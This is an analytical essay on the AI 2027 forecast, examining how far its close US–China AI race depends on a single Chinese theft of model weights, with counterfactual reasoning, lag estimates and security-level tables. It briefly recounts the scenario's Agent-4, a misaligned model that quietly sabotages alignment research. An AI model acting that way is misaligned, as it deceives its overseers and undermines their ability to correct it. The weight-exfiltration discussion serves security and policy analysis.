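# How much the US–China race in AI forecasts depends on a single theft of model weights

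## The theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story that forecasts how artificial intelligence might develop over the rest of the 2020s. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a research group, after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research and by the end of 2027 reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival, trails it. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time, and by August DeepCent is two months behind. In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers want to take a newer and more dangerous model out of use, and the two-month gap is the main argument against doing so.

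The forecast in AI 2027 doesn't need China's theft of Agent-2 if the race would have been close anyway. Otherwise, much of the pressure on the story's American decision-makers comes from a single successful act of espionage.

### Weights, compute and lag

Current AI models are large artificial neural networks, and a model's weights are the numbers that make up its network. Finding good values for them takes months of training on very expensive machines. Agent-2's weights are stored in a file of a few terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model and train it further. Spies can also steal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods a company uses to build its models. Many of these are simple enough to pass on in conversation, so they also leak through hiring and gossip.

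Compute is computing power, mainly in the form of specialised chips. AI companies need it to train and run models and to test research ideas. Since 2022, US export controls have limited the sale of the most advanced chips to China, which is why DeepCent has less compute than OpenBrain throughout the story.

AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for every part of research, including the wait for experiments to finish. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms account for about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which faster research doesn't speed up. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

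A lag is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current capability. The same lag represents more research as the multiplier rises. Two months contain three months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research at a multiplier of 1.5, and more than four years' worth at 25. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that open-source models in the story are one to two years behind the leading companies, while the climb from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. So when the leaders pass the human level, the open models are only somewhat better than those of 2025 and provide no check on the leaders. A Chinese company that far behind would also be out of the race, but one with a two-month lag would still be competing.

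### How the authors arrived at the story

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on the scenario full-time. Romeo Dean worked part-time and forecast compute and security, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more readable. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that version and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (war games in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments) and comments from more than 100 people. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending. In the first ending they reached, which they think is more likely, the United States races on and loses control of its AI. They added a second, in which OpenBrain slows down, to show how things might go better from nearly the same starting point.

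It is harder to tell how probable each event was meant to be. Lifland discussed this with the podcaster Daniel Filan in *50* (2026), an episode of Filan's series on AI safety research. On the large questions, such as when advanced AI arrives, whether it is misaligned and how far the government gets involved, the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. Lifland gave the specific goals of the story's AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because any exact guess about them will probably be wrong. He also said that choosing the most likely event at every step makes a story too calm. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few such events.

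The theft in AI 2027 is more than a detail but less central than the scenario's large questions. The choice of model and month is a detail. But the AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario lists among the main takeaways that no American AI project is on track to be secure by 2027 against a state trying to steal its models. The project included the theft at least partly because it believed the danger was real.

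The year in the title, 2027, was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of AI that can do all human intellectual work. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland when AI 2027 was published. By January 2026 these had moved back to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

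The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding back from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest shift came in November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In the scenario it arrives in August 2027. They added that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for it, and perhaps the weights.

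### 2026: China falls behind

The contest begins well before the theft. In early 2026 OpenBrain is using a model called Agent-1 to do its research 1.5 times as fast, and its executives realise that security now matters more. A year earlier the worst an intruder could steal was algorithmic secrets, but if China stole Agent-1, it could speed up its own research by nearly 50%.

In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models by mid-2026, and China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. The AI Futures Project explains both figures in footnotes. The 12% corresponds to 3 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip), twice what China had a year before. The project expects 800,000 of the 1.5 million added that year to come from chips by the Chinese firm Huawei, 450,000 from smuggling and 250,000 from legal imports. The six-month lag is an informed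 guess from one pair of models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was competitive with o1, a model OpenAI had released in December 2024. The project judged the true gap to be wider than the one month between those releases, since OpenAI had probably had something as good as R1 in-house for several months before o1 came out.

China's leader commits to the race. The government starts to merge the country's AI companies into a collective under DeepCent and sends more than 80% of new chips to the Centralized Development Zone, a guarded site beside a nuclear power plant. China is still losing ground in algorithms because its researchers have weaker models to help them, which gives it a motive to steal OpenBrain's model weights. Chinese intelligence has been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years, but the weights are much harder to get. The planners expect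 only one chance, since OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. They have to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model that will be more heavily guarded.

### February 2027: the theft and the American answer

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. It triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain uses it for research and does not release it publicly. China waits until February to steal the weights, shortly after OpenBrain has shown Agent-2 to the American government. OpenBrain detects the transfer the same morning and tells the White House.

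The United States responds first by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and requiring a government clearance for everyone who works on the company's models. By May, a similar theft would take more than three months, and American agencies are confident they would detect a more ambitious attempt in advance. The President also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. These fail to do serious damage because 40% of China's AI compute is by then in the Centralized Development Zone, which China has cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

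DeepCent does not benefit from Agent-2 immediately. It has about half of OpenBrain's processing power, in a mixture of older and less compatible chips, and software written for one kind runs badly on another. Fixing this mostly takes patient engineering, which Agent-2 does well. Within a month or so, DeepCent is using its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

Meanwhile, in March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and a multiplier of 4 on algorithmic progress. By June the multiplier is 10, which AI 2027 equates to about a year of progress every month.

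### August to October 2027: two months behind

AI 2027 describes both sides in full only for August. By then DeepCent is using Agent-2 and has trained it further, but it is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. Its multiplier is 10, compared with 25 for the US, and it is two months behind. That lag is consistent with the multipliers, since OpenBrain's was 10 in June.

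| Date in the story | OpenBrain | DeepCent and China |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, multiplier 1.5 | |
| Mid-2026 | | About six months behind; China has 12% of world AI compute |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, multiplier 3 | |
| February 2027 | Twice DeepCent's compute | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, multiplier 4 | DeepCent is learning to run Agent-2 efficiently |
| June 2027 | Multiplier 10 | |
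| August 2027 | Multiplier 25; 20% of world AI compute | Two months behind; multiplier 10; 10% of world AI compute |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, multiplier about 50 | Two months behind |
| October 2027 | Government joins in oversight | Two months behind |

Both governments now understand what is happening. The White House tightens the chip restrictions and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy in the company. It also draws up plans to give OpenBrain the data centres of other American firms, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. It asks the Pentagon to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. Some officials in Beijing want to try to steal the weights again, while others want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China would also welcome an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats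 fail.

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers meant to give it. The company's safety researchers find that Agent-4 seems to be quietly sabotaging work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the intended goals. They ask the company to shelve it and go back to Agent-3. The evidence is circumstantial, and the argument against stopping is that DeepCent is "just two months behind". In October an employee leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain's leadership to oversee the company. The committee hears the same arguments for and against stopping, including that DeepCent is two months behind. The story then splits, and in the ending that *AI 2027* treats as more likely, the committee votes to continue.

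### What keeps China close

Members of the AI 2027 team have said fairly directly that the theft helps China stay close to the United States. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his Astral Codex Ten post launching the scenario, Alexander writes that China "steals the weights of the leading American AI, and maintains near-parity". In the project's summary, the theft increases the competitive pressure by cutting America's lead time. Lifland was the most explicit, telling Filan that China "was well behind before" and that at the moment of decision it is still not far behind "because of the model weight theft".

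"Near-parity" loosely describes a rival with a multiplier of 10 when the leader's is 25. The team's own numbers also vary. The gap after the theft is two months in the scenario, but in AI Futures Project's follow-up, *Why America Wins*, China is three to six months behind through 2028 and never fully catches up, although it steals both secrets and weights. A six-month gap would leave China no closer than DeepCent was before the theft.

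China also has advantages in the story that don't depend on the February theft. Spies pass on OpenBrain's secrets until August, and by the time the last of them is caught, China knows the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. China has also pooled nearly all its compute behind DeepCent, while America's is spread over several companies. Without the theft, DeepCent would still be well informed and fairly well equipped.

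AI 2027 doesn't say how far behind DeepCent was just before the theft, only that it was six months behind in mid-2026 and that China was slipping. OpenBrain's American competitors, which have good chips but no stolen weights, offer a rough comparison for how DeepCent would have done without the theft. In July 2027 they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so their public products are about six months behind, though their unreleased models may be better. DeepCent, with worse chips and no stolen weights, seems unlikely to have done much better than these companies unless its spies made up the difference.

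Some critics see the closeness of the race as a storytelling choice. One contributor to *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the arms race with a Chinese company the piece's "primary driving plot and conflict" and objects that Chinese AI is always misaligned in it, while American AI at least has a chance of being aligned. The objection concerns the story's overall slant more than the theft, and it does not show that a close race is improbable.

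The two-month lag in October is more suspect. In its August section, AI 2027 says the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink, because DeepCent has fewer chips, faces new export restrictions, has lost its last spy and must train its own models from then on. For the lag to still be two months in October, DeepCent would by then need what OpenBrain had in August, including a multiplier of about 25. It would have to go from 10 to 25 in the same two months that OpenBrain took, with half the compute. The stolen weights can explain DeepCent's position in August, but they do much less to explain why it is no further behind in October, when the committee votes.

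## What it means for a forecast to depend on one event

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland told Filan that the theft explains China's closeness in the scenario. His claim is about what happens in the story, and it leaves open how close the race would have been without the theft.

### A measure of dependence

A simple measure of dependence, D, compares two probabilities:

D = P(outcome if theft) − P(outcome if no theft)

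Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of DeepCent being within three months of OpenBrain in October 2027 is 0.9 if the theft happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. D, the difference between the two, is then 0.6, and the forecast of a close race depends heavily on the theft, because without it the race probably isn't close. If the probability without the theft is 0.8 instead, D is only 0.1. A writer could then leave the theft out and still forecast a close race, so the theft would be mostly a dramatic device.

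Philosophers have used the same comparison to define causes. In the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), one event causes another if the second is more probable given the first than without it. David Lewis's stricter account, described in the encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), requires that the chance of the effect would have been "much less" without the cause. The definition does not specify how much less, and there is likewise no exact value of D at which a device becomes a load-bearing premise.

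The probability of the theft, p, affects the overall forecast, which equals P(outcome if no theft) + p × D, but it doesn't affect D.

| Probability of the theft | Chance of a close race if D = 0.6 (0.9 against 0.3) | Chance of a close race if D = 0.1 (0.9 against 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

If D is 0.6, anyone unsure about the theft must also be unsure about the race, but if D is 0.1, even completely misjudging Chinese espionage changes the forecast by at most 10 percentage points.

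It is easy to conflate p and D, though combining them is right for some purposes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the future events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 experts and forecasters, turned the answers into 75 questions, and asked eight people with excellent forecasting records how likely each event was and how far it would shift their estimates. They then ranked the questions by the size of the expected shift, so an event that would change everyone's mind but will almost certainly never happen gets a low score.

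This is a good way to choose what to watch for, but it doesn't measure how much a forecast depends on an event. In the simplest version, the expected shift from learning whether the theft happened is 2p(1 − p)D, where p is the probability of the theft. With D at 0.6, the expected shift is 0.3 if p is 50%, but only about 0.01 if p is 1% or 99%. A forecaster who is almost sure that China will steal the weights learns almost nothing from the news that it has, though the close race may depend entirely on the theft.

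### What "without the theft" means

The two probabilities can differ even if the theft has no effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, storms often follow a drop in a barometer's mercury because falling air pressure causes both. Something similar could be true of the theft. China is more likely to steal weights if its spies are very good and American security is poor. In that case, DeepCent probably also has many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, and would be closer to OpenBrain than expected even if the stolen weights were useless.

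Lewis dealt with this by holding the past fixed. To ask what would have happened without an event, one imagines a world that matches the real one until just before the event, makes the smallest change that prevents it, and works out what follows. For AI 2027, that means keeping everything the same up to February 2027, including the spies inside OpenBrain and the chips in the Centralized Development Zone, and then supposing that the theft fails.

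A version of the forecast without the theft still has to specify why the theft doesn't happen. If OpenBrain catches the attempt, it tightens its security and the US government becomes alarmed, much as in the story. If China never tries, OpenBrain stays vulnerable for longer and China might steal a better model in the spring. A no-theft version has to exclude that later theft as well, because otherwise comparing it with the original only shows the effect of stealing early rather than late.

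### Causes with a backup

The theft could have a low D and still be the cause of the close race. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, having agreed that one of them will shoot. The first shoots him dead, so the second holds his fire. The first assassin caused the death, but the dictator would have died anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In overdetermination, both assassins fire and their bullets hit at the same moment, when either alone would have killed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses both examples and notes that Lewis thought people's judgements about overdetermination were too unclear to test a theory with.

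So Lifland can be right about the story even if D is small. Perhaps having Agent-2 lets DeepCent abandon a training programme that would have produced something as good, in which case the theft pre-empts DeepCent's own work. Or perhaps the secrets that China's spies keep sending after February would have been enough by themselves to keep the race close, and the close race is overdetermined. Pooling its chips might also have kept China close without the theft. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project expects pooling to keep China fairly close even with a fifth of America's compute.

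A backup may also arrive late. In another standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's flies through the same spot a moment later. Without Suzy, the bottle would have broken slightly later. A delay matters much more in a race than it does for a bottle. If DeepCent could have matched Agent-2 by July without stealing anything, the theft saved it five months, which is how long it takes in AI 2027 to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher.

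The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described a case in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett thought common sense would deny that the rain caused the fire but accept that it caused the delay. Similarly, the theft may change when China reaches a given level but not whether it does, so the outcome in D needs a date. D could be close to zero for "China builds a superhuman coder eventually" and large for "China has one by August 2027".

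### Four things the theft might decide

The theft most directly affects the size of the lag, because it gives DeepCent the weights. It probably has a much smaller effect on the speed of development at the frontier. OpenBrain still has Agent-2 after the theft and builds Agent-3 from it, so superintelligence would arrive at roughly the same time with or without the theft. The theft both hinders and helps OpenBrain, which loses some staff because of the new clearance rules but finds the government keener to help because it fears China.

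The theft affects both the lag and what leaders believe about it, and these are separate outcomes. AI Futures Project writes that the theft "heightens the sense of an ongoing arms race". The theft also gives American officials unusually good information, because they know which model DeepCent has and when it got it. Without it, they would have to rely on intelligence reports and whatever Chinese companies chose to release, and they might think DeepCent was two months behind when it was really six, or the reverse. A failed attempt could alarm them almost as much as a successful one without bringing DeepCent any closer.

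Finally, the theft can affect what leaders choose. Suppose that OpenBrain's oversight committee votes to continue with probability 0.9 if DeepCent is within three months and 0.7 if it is further behind. If the theft affects the vote only by shortening the lag, its D for the vote is its D for the lag multiplied by the difference the lag makes to the probability of continuing. With the earlier figure of 0.6 for the lag, the D for the vote is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.12, so the theft would be load-bearing for the lag but mostly a device for the decision.

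The decision may have backup causes too. Lifland told AXRP that if several American companies were close together, they would be racing each other as well as China, and wouldn't trust one another. A committee worried about an American competitor might vote to continue no matter how far behind DeepCent was.

### Looking back and looking forward

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of a lag of "two months". The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. People who quote a lag usually mean the backward-looking one, which they can calculate from past results, while the forward-looking one is a forecast. For example, the research group Epoch AI gives a backward-looking lag when it reports that Chinese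 models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

If the follower retraces the leader's path at the same speed, the two lags are equal. They differ when the leader speeds up and the follower can't. Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. Suppose a follower is seven points behind and hasn't learned to build reasoning models. The backward lag is six months, because the leader took that long to gain those seven points, but the follower will need 14 months to gain them.

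The forward lag today equals the backward lag on the day the follower reaches the leader's current position, so DeepCent's two-month lag in October implies a two-month forward lag in August. If DeepCent's multiplier instead stayed at 10 while OpenBrain's rose evenly from 10 in June to 25 in August, DeepCent would take about three and a half months to repeat the algorithmic research that OpenBrain did in those two months. DeepCent's multiplier would presumably rise during that time, so the forward lag in August is probably between two and three and a half months.

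The committee hears only that DeepCent is two months behind. The forward lag, which is the time DeepCent would need to catch up if OpenBrain stopped, is more useful for deciding whether to pause.

scaling01 estimated both lags for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its preliminary index score of about 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. For the forward lag, scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had come out in April with an estimated score of 161. Moonshot's own trend pointed to late December, about eight and a half months after Mythos Preview's release. The trend for the best Chinese models overall pointed to March 2027, a lag of 11 months.

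These calculations use public release dates, but companies have their models before the public does. Anthropic's staff had some version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its release. If a leader typically holds its models back for four months and a follower for one, a measured lag of five months is really a lag of eight. The forward lag is even harder to estimate because outsiders don't know what level the follower has to reach. scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up largely because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models.

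The two-month gap between DeepCent and OpenBrain is between their internal models, and OpenBrain's are often at least a few months ahead of anything the public can see. Comparing that gap with one between released models makes the real China's position look more like the fictional one than it is.

### What a single storyline can show

AI 2027 gives evidence about only one of the two probabilities in D. Its two endings split in October, eight months after the theft, so the theft happens in both. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges the general problem that a scenario follows one path, and readers can't tell from it which details the outcome depends on or how confident the authors were in each.

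Detail can also make an event seem more likely than it is, because people overrate the likelihood of what they can easily picture. In AI 2027's account of the theft, about 25 servers each leak roughly 4% of the file, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. These details make the theft vivid and show one way it could work, but they don't help predict how the race would go if it failed.

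A feature's presence in the final draft also doesn't show that the authors thought it important. By the time they published, they had begun to suspect that the leading American companies would be close together. Lifland told AXRP that they kept OpenBrain's clear lead anyway because large changes affect the whole scenario and are hard to make quickly.

Writing a scenario out in full makes it easier to see whether its parts fit together. AI Futures Project planned a later scenario in which the United States and China would agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. The team then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without ways to verify it, many of which didn't exist yet, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop them. Critics can also change one event in a written scenario and follow the consequences.

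The project's tabletop exercise, which it has run more than 30 times, doesn't test what happens without the theft. Players have invaded Taiwan and, in a few games, fought a third world war, but China has the weights from the start. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the game begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it. This puts China closer to the US than it is in the scenario, where it steals Agent-2 and the superhuman coder is Agent-3. The project starts the game there because it regards this as the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Part of its reasoning is that it doubts any company's security will be good enough to stop China in the near future.

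## What stolen weights give a lab that is behind

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) expects China to stay about six months behind the best American models until it steals the weights in early 2027. By August, DeepCent is two months behind. On the project's figures, the theft and everything DeepCent does with the weights shorten the lag by about four months.

Other estimates are much higher. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft by a rival state could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". But a theft could save years only for a country that was years behind. The estimate would fit DeepCent only if it meant years of research at the ordinary pace, which OpenBrain completes in months.

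### What the thief gains

Most obviously, the lab gets a finished model without paying to train it. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For a lab short of chips, the time saved probably matters more than the money. AI Futures Project estimates that OpenBrain's first giant data centres could complete a training run of 10^28 operations in 150 days. A lab with half the computing power and the same methods would need 300 days, and would have few chips left for other work during that time.

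A lab that steals a model's weights still has to pay to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a future in which training runs stop growing and companies improve their models mainly by letting them work longer on each task. Running a leading model on the scale its makers do would then cost far more than training it, so the theft would save the lab only the smaller of the two costs.

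DeepCent mainly wants Agent-2 as a research workforce. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, although its "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. DeepCent would gain less because it already has some AI help, which Dean estimates multiplies its pace by 1.5 at the end of 2026. If Agent-2 worked as well for DeepCent as for OpenBrain, it would double DeepCent's existing pace.

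The same correction applies to Agent-1. AI Futures Project puts the gain from stealing it at nearly 50%, which seems to compare Agent-1 with having almost no AI help. Dean puts DeepCent's multiplier at 1.15 at the end of 2025, so a rise to 1.5 would be a gain of about 30%.

Other reasons to steal a model are weaker. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that a state selling access to a stolen model would struggle to match the original company's prices. Another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but they are worth less if free models are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee thinks theft is most worthwhile when the model is unreleased and speeds up AI research a lot, and Agent-2 meets both conditions.

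DeepCent can also have Agent-2 solve problems and train other models on the best solutions. OpenBrain does this with three data centres full of Agent-2 copies producing training data. Chinese companies already learn from the answers of American models that are on sale, according to a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). But OpenBrain doesn't sell access to Agent-2, so DeepCent can't learn from it that way.

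With the weights, DeepCent can also train Agent-2 further, which is much cheaper than building a model of that quality from scratch, and it has done so by August. Most of these benefits begin in late March, because DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

### What stays with the leader

By late March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which relies on two advances that the stolen file doesn't contain. One lets the model reason at length without writing its thoughts as text. The other is a training loop in which the model uses a lot of computing power to find good answers and then learns to produce equally good answers quickly.

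DeepCent also lacks much of what OpenBrain uses to improve Agent-2. OpenBrain updates the weights every day, so the thieves have only one day's version. The updates draw on a growing collection of video games, coding problems and research tasks, and on recordings of people doing long tasks. AI Futures Project assumes the recordings alone take the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers and cost about $4 billion a year. DeepCent has to build its own collection, though Agent-2 can help.

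Banerjee writes that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network, but few insights from the research behind it. If the company trained the model on internal documents or keeps training it while it works, the thief might also learn the company's methods by asking the model. This might apply to OpenBrain's Agent-2, which never stops learning. A commenter on Banerjee's post doubted that today's models have seen such information in training.

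Stealing the weights doesn't give a thief OpenBrain's staff or chips, and a thief with few of either would gain little. In the scenario, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these aren't very useful to Russia because it has no notable AI project. Weights would probably be more useful, since Russia could at least run the model for hacking or intelligence work, but it couldn't do much AI research with them. Stolen weights most help a lab that has the resources to use them but is far enough behind to need them, as DeepCent is in February 2027.

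### How a stolen model ages

A lab that steals a model saves the cost of building an equally good one, and that cost keeps falling. Ord estimates that it falls by about a factor of four per year because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, a model would cost half as much to replace six months after the theft. For example, Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, and in Dean's forecast DeepCent reaches 1.5 by itself by December, so a copy stolen at the start of the year would be nearly worthless to DeepCent by the end of it.

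The stolen model also falls further behind the leader's newest one, and faster when AI is doing the leader's research. If AI multiplied the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research by a constant 1.5, OpenBrain would do nine months' worth of ordinary research in the six months after the theft. Its multiplier instead rises from 3 to 25 over that time, so it does four to five years' worth.

Training costs also fall faster. In an example from AI Futures Project, the cost of training a model of a certain quality has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, though perhaps only five to ten times before further savings became very hard to find. With a multiplier of 10, it would halve about every five weeks. DeepCent would benefit only to the extent that it found or stole the methods behind these savings.

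DeepCent's head start from the theft shrinks for the same reason. OpenBrain's multiplier was around 2 in the second half of 2026, so the six months by which DeepCent trailed Agent-2 amounted to about a year of ordinary research. By August 2027, OpenBrain does that much in about two weeks. The theft still matters in August mainly because DeepCent has been using Agent-2 since March to speed up its own work.

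### Whether China would steal only once

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. AI 2027 includes exactly one theft, of Agent-2. One of its authors wrote after publication that it had been a toss-up whether China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and recalled two main reasons for stopping at Agent-2. OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower. And since China was only two or three months behind during 2027, it had too little to gain from a second theft to justify the extra time and effort.

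The timing strengthens the second reason. After the February theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres. Agent-3's weights take up about 10 terabytes, and copying them out would now take more than three months. If Chinese spies started in May, they would finish in August with a three-month-old model, which would be worse than DeepCent's own models because those are only two months behind.

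But that argument holds only if the first theft succeeded. If DeepCent had never obtained Agent-2 and was six months behind in August, a three-month-old model would be worth stealing. Preventing the February theft would therefore give China a stronger reason to try again later.

A reviewer who commented on the scenario before its release now expects a second theft. The reviewer guesses that China would steal at least what later training had added to Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights, but still thinks a single theft is plausible. One reason to expect a second theft is that companies have been moving towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from what succeeds. If stealing 10 terabytes takes three months, stealing a 2-terabyte model at the same speed would take 18 days. The reviewer also thinks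 that thieves could compress models more than the scenario assumed, and might be able to transfer what reinforcement learning had added into a different model. Dean also expected the files to shrink, from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December.

China's chances of stealing again also depend on whether anyone notices the first theft. In the story OpenBrain detects it the same morning. But ten participants in a January 2025 security workshop gave the US government only a 47% chance of finding out about a theft of this kind within a month. If nobody noticed, OpenBrain would have much less reason to close its connections, and China could try to steal Agent-3 in the same way. Banerjee, like the planners in the story, thinks attackers might have only one chance, but wouldn't be surprised if they had many.

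Only a few thefts would fit into the scenario. The reviewer notes that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so two thefts would mean losing two of the three. Progress is also so fast that there is time for only a few operations lasting a month or more.

Assuming a single theft is therefore a simplification, and it may overstate how good OpenBrain's security is. If China could steal again, the close race would depend less on the February theft and more on whether American companies can protect their weights at all in 2027.

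### The steady leak of secrets

Algorithmic secrets are easier to steal than weights, so Dean rates OpenBrain's security separately for each. The ratings extend a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, in which each higher level corresponds to a stronger attacker. Level 3 is a major criminal group or an insider, with a budget of up to $1 million. Level 4 is a standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency, with up to $10 million. Level 5 is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states, with up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people.

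To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing its best model in under two months. For secrets, it must have a 95% chance of stopping the attacker from getting more than 1 of the most useful 10 kilobytes of information from the past month. A kilobyte is about one long paragraph.

| Date | OpenBrain's security level for weights | Its level for secrets | Employees with access to important secrets | Employees leaking them to China |
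|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

At the end of 2026, OpenBrain can protect its weights from criminal groups, but it can't protect its secrets from them. Dean thought that even an amateur might have obtained important secrets from an American company in early 2025, for instance by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

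Secrets are hard to protect partly because stealing them requires transferring so little data. Dean writes that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but the figures given, 1 kilobyte a month and 2 terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion. Closing fast internet connections does not stop a leak that small.

The main defence is to give fewer people access. Dean expects OpenBrain to cut the number from 2,000 to 300 in the first four months of 2027, as AI takes over more of the research and the government gets involved after the theft. That would also reduce the number of employees who are leaking from 20 to 3. The number of leakers is a guess based partly on history. Dean started from a rate of 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project, and raised it to 1% for 2026. The workshop participants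 thought there was about an even chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government had selected them to avoid this.

### Whether weights or secrets matter more

By February 2027, after years of espionage, DeepCent is still about six months behind. It might have been further behind without the stolen secrets, but the gap shrinks only after China steals the weights.

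After February, the secrets become more important. Agent-2 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 3 in January, and OpenBrain takes five months to raise it to 10. DeepCent starts using Agent-2 efficiently in late March and also reaches 10 about five months later, with half the compute. OpenBrain needs two major advances in training methods along the way, and DeepCent could hardly match its pace if it had to discover them itself. It presumably doesn't have to, since its spies pass on the design of Agent-3.

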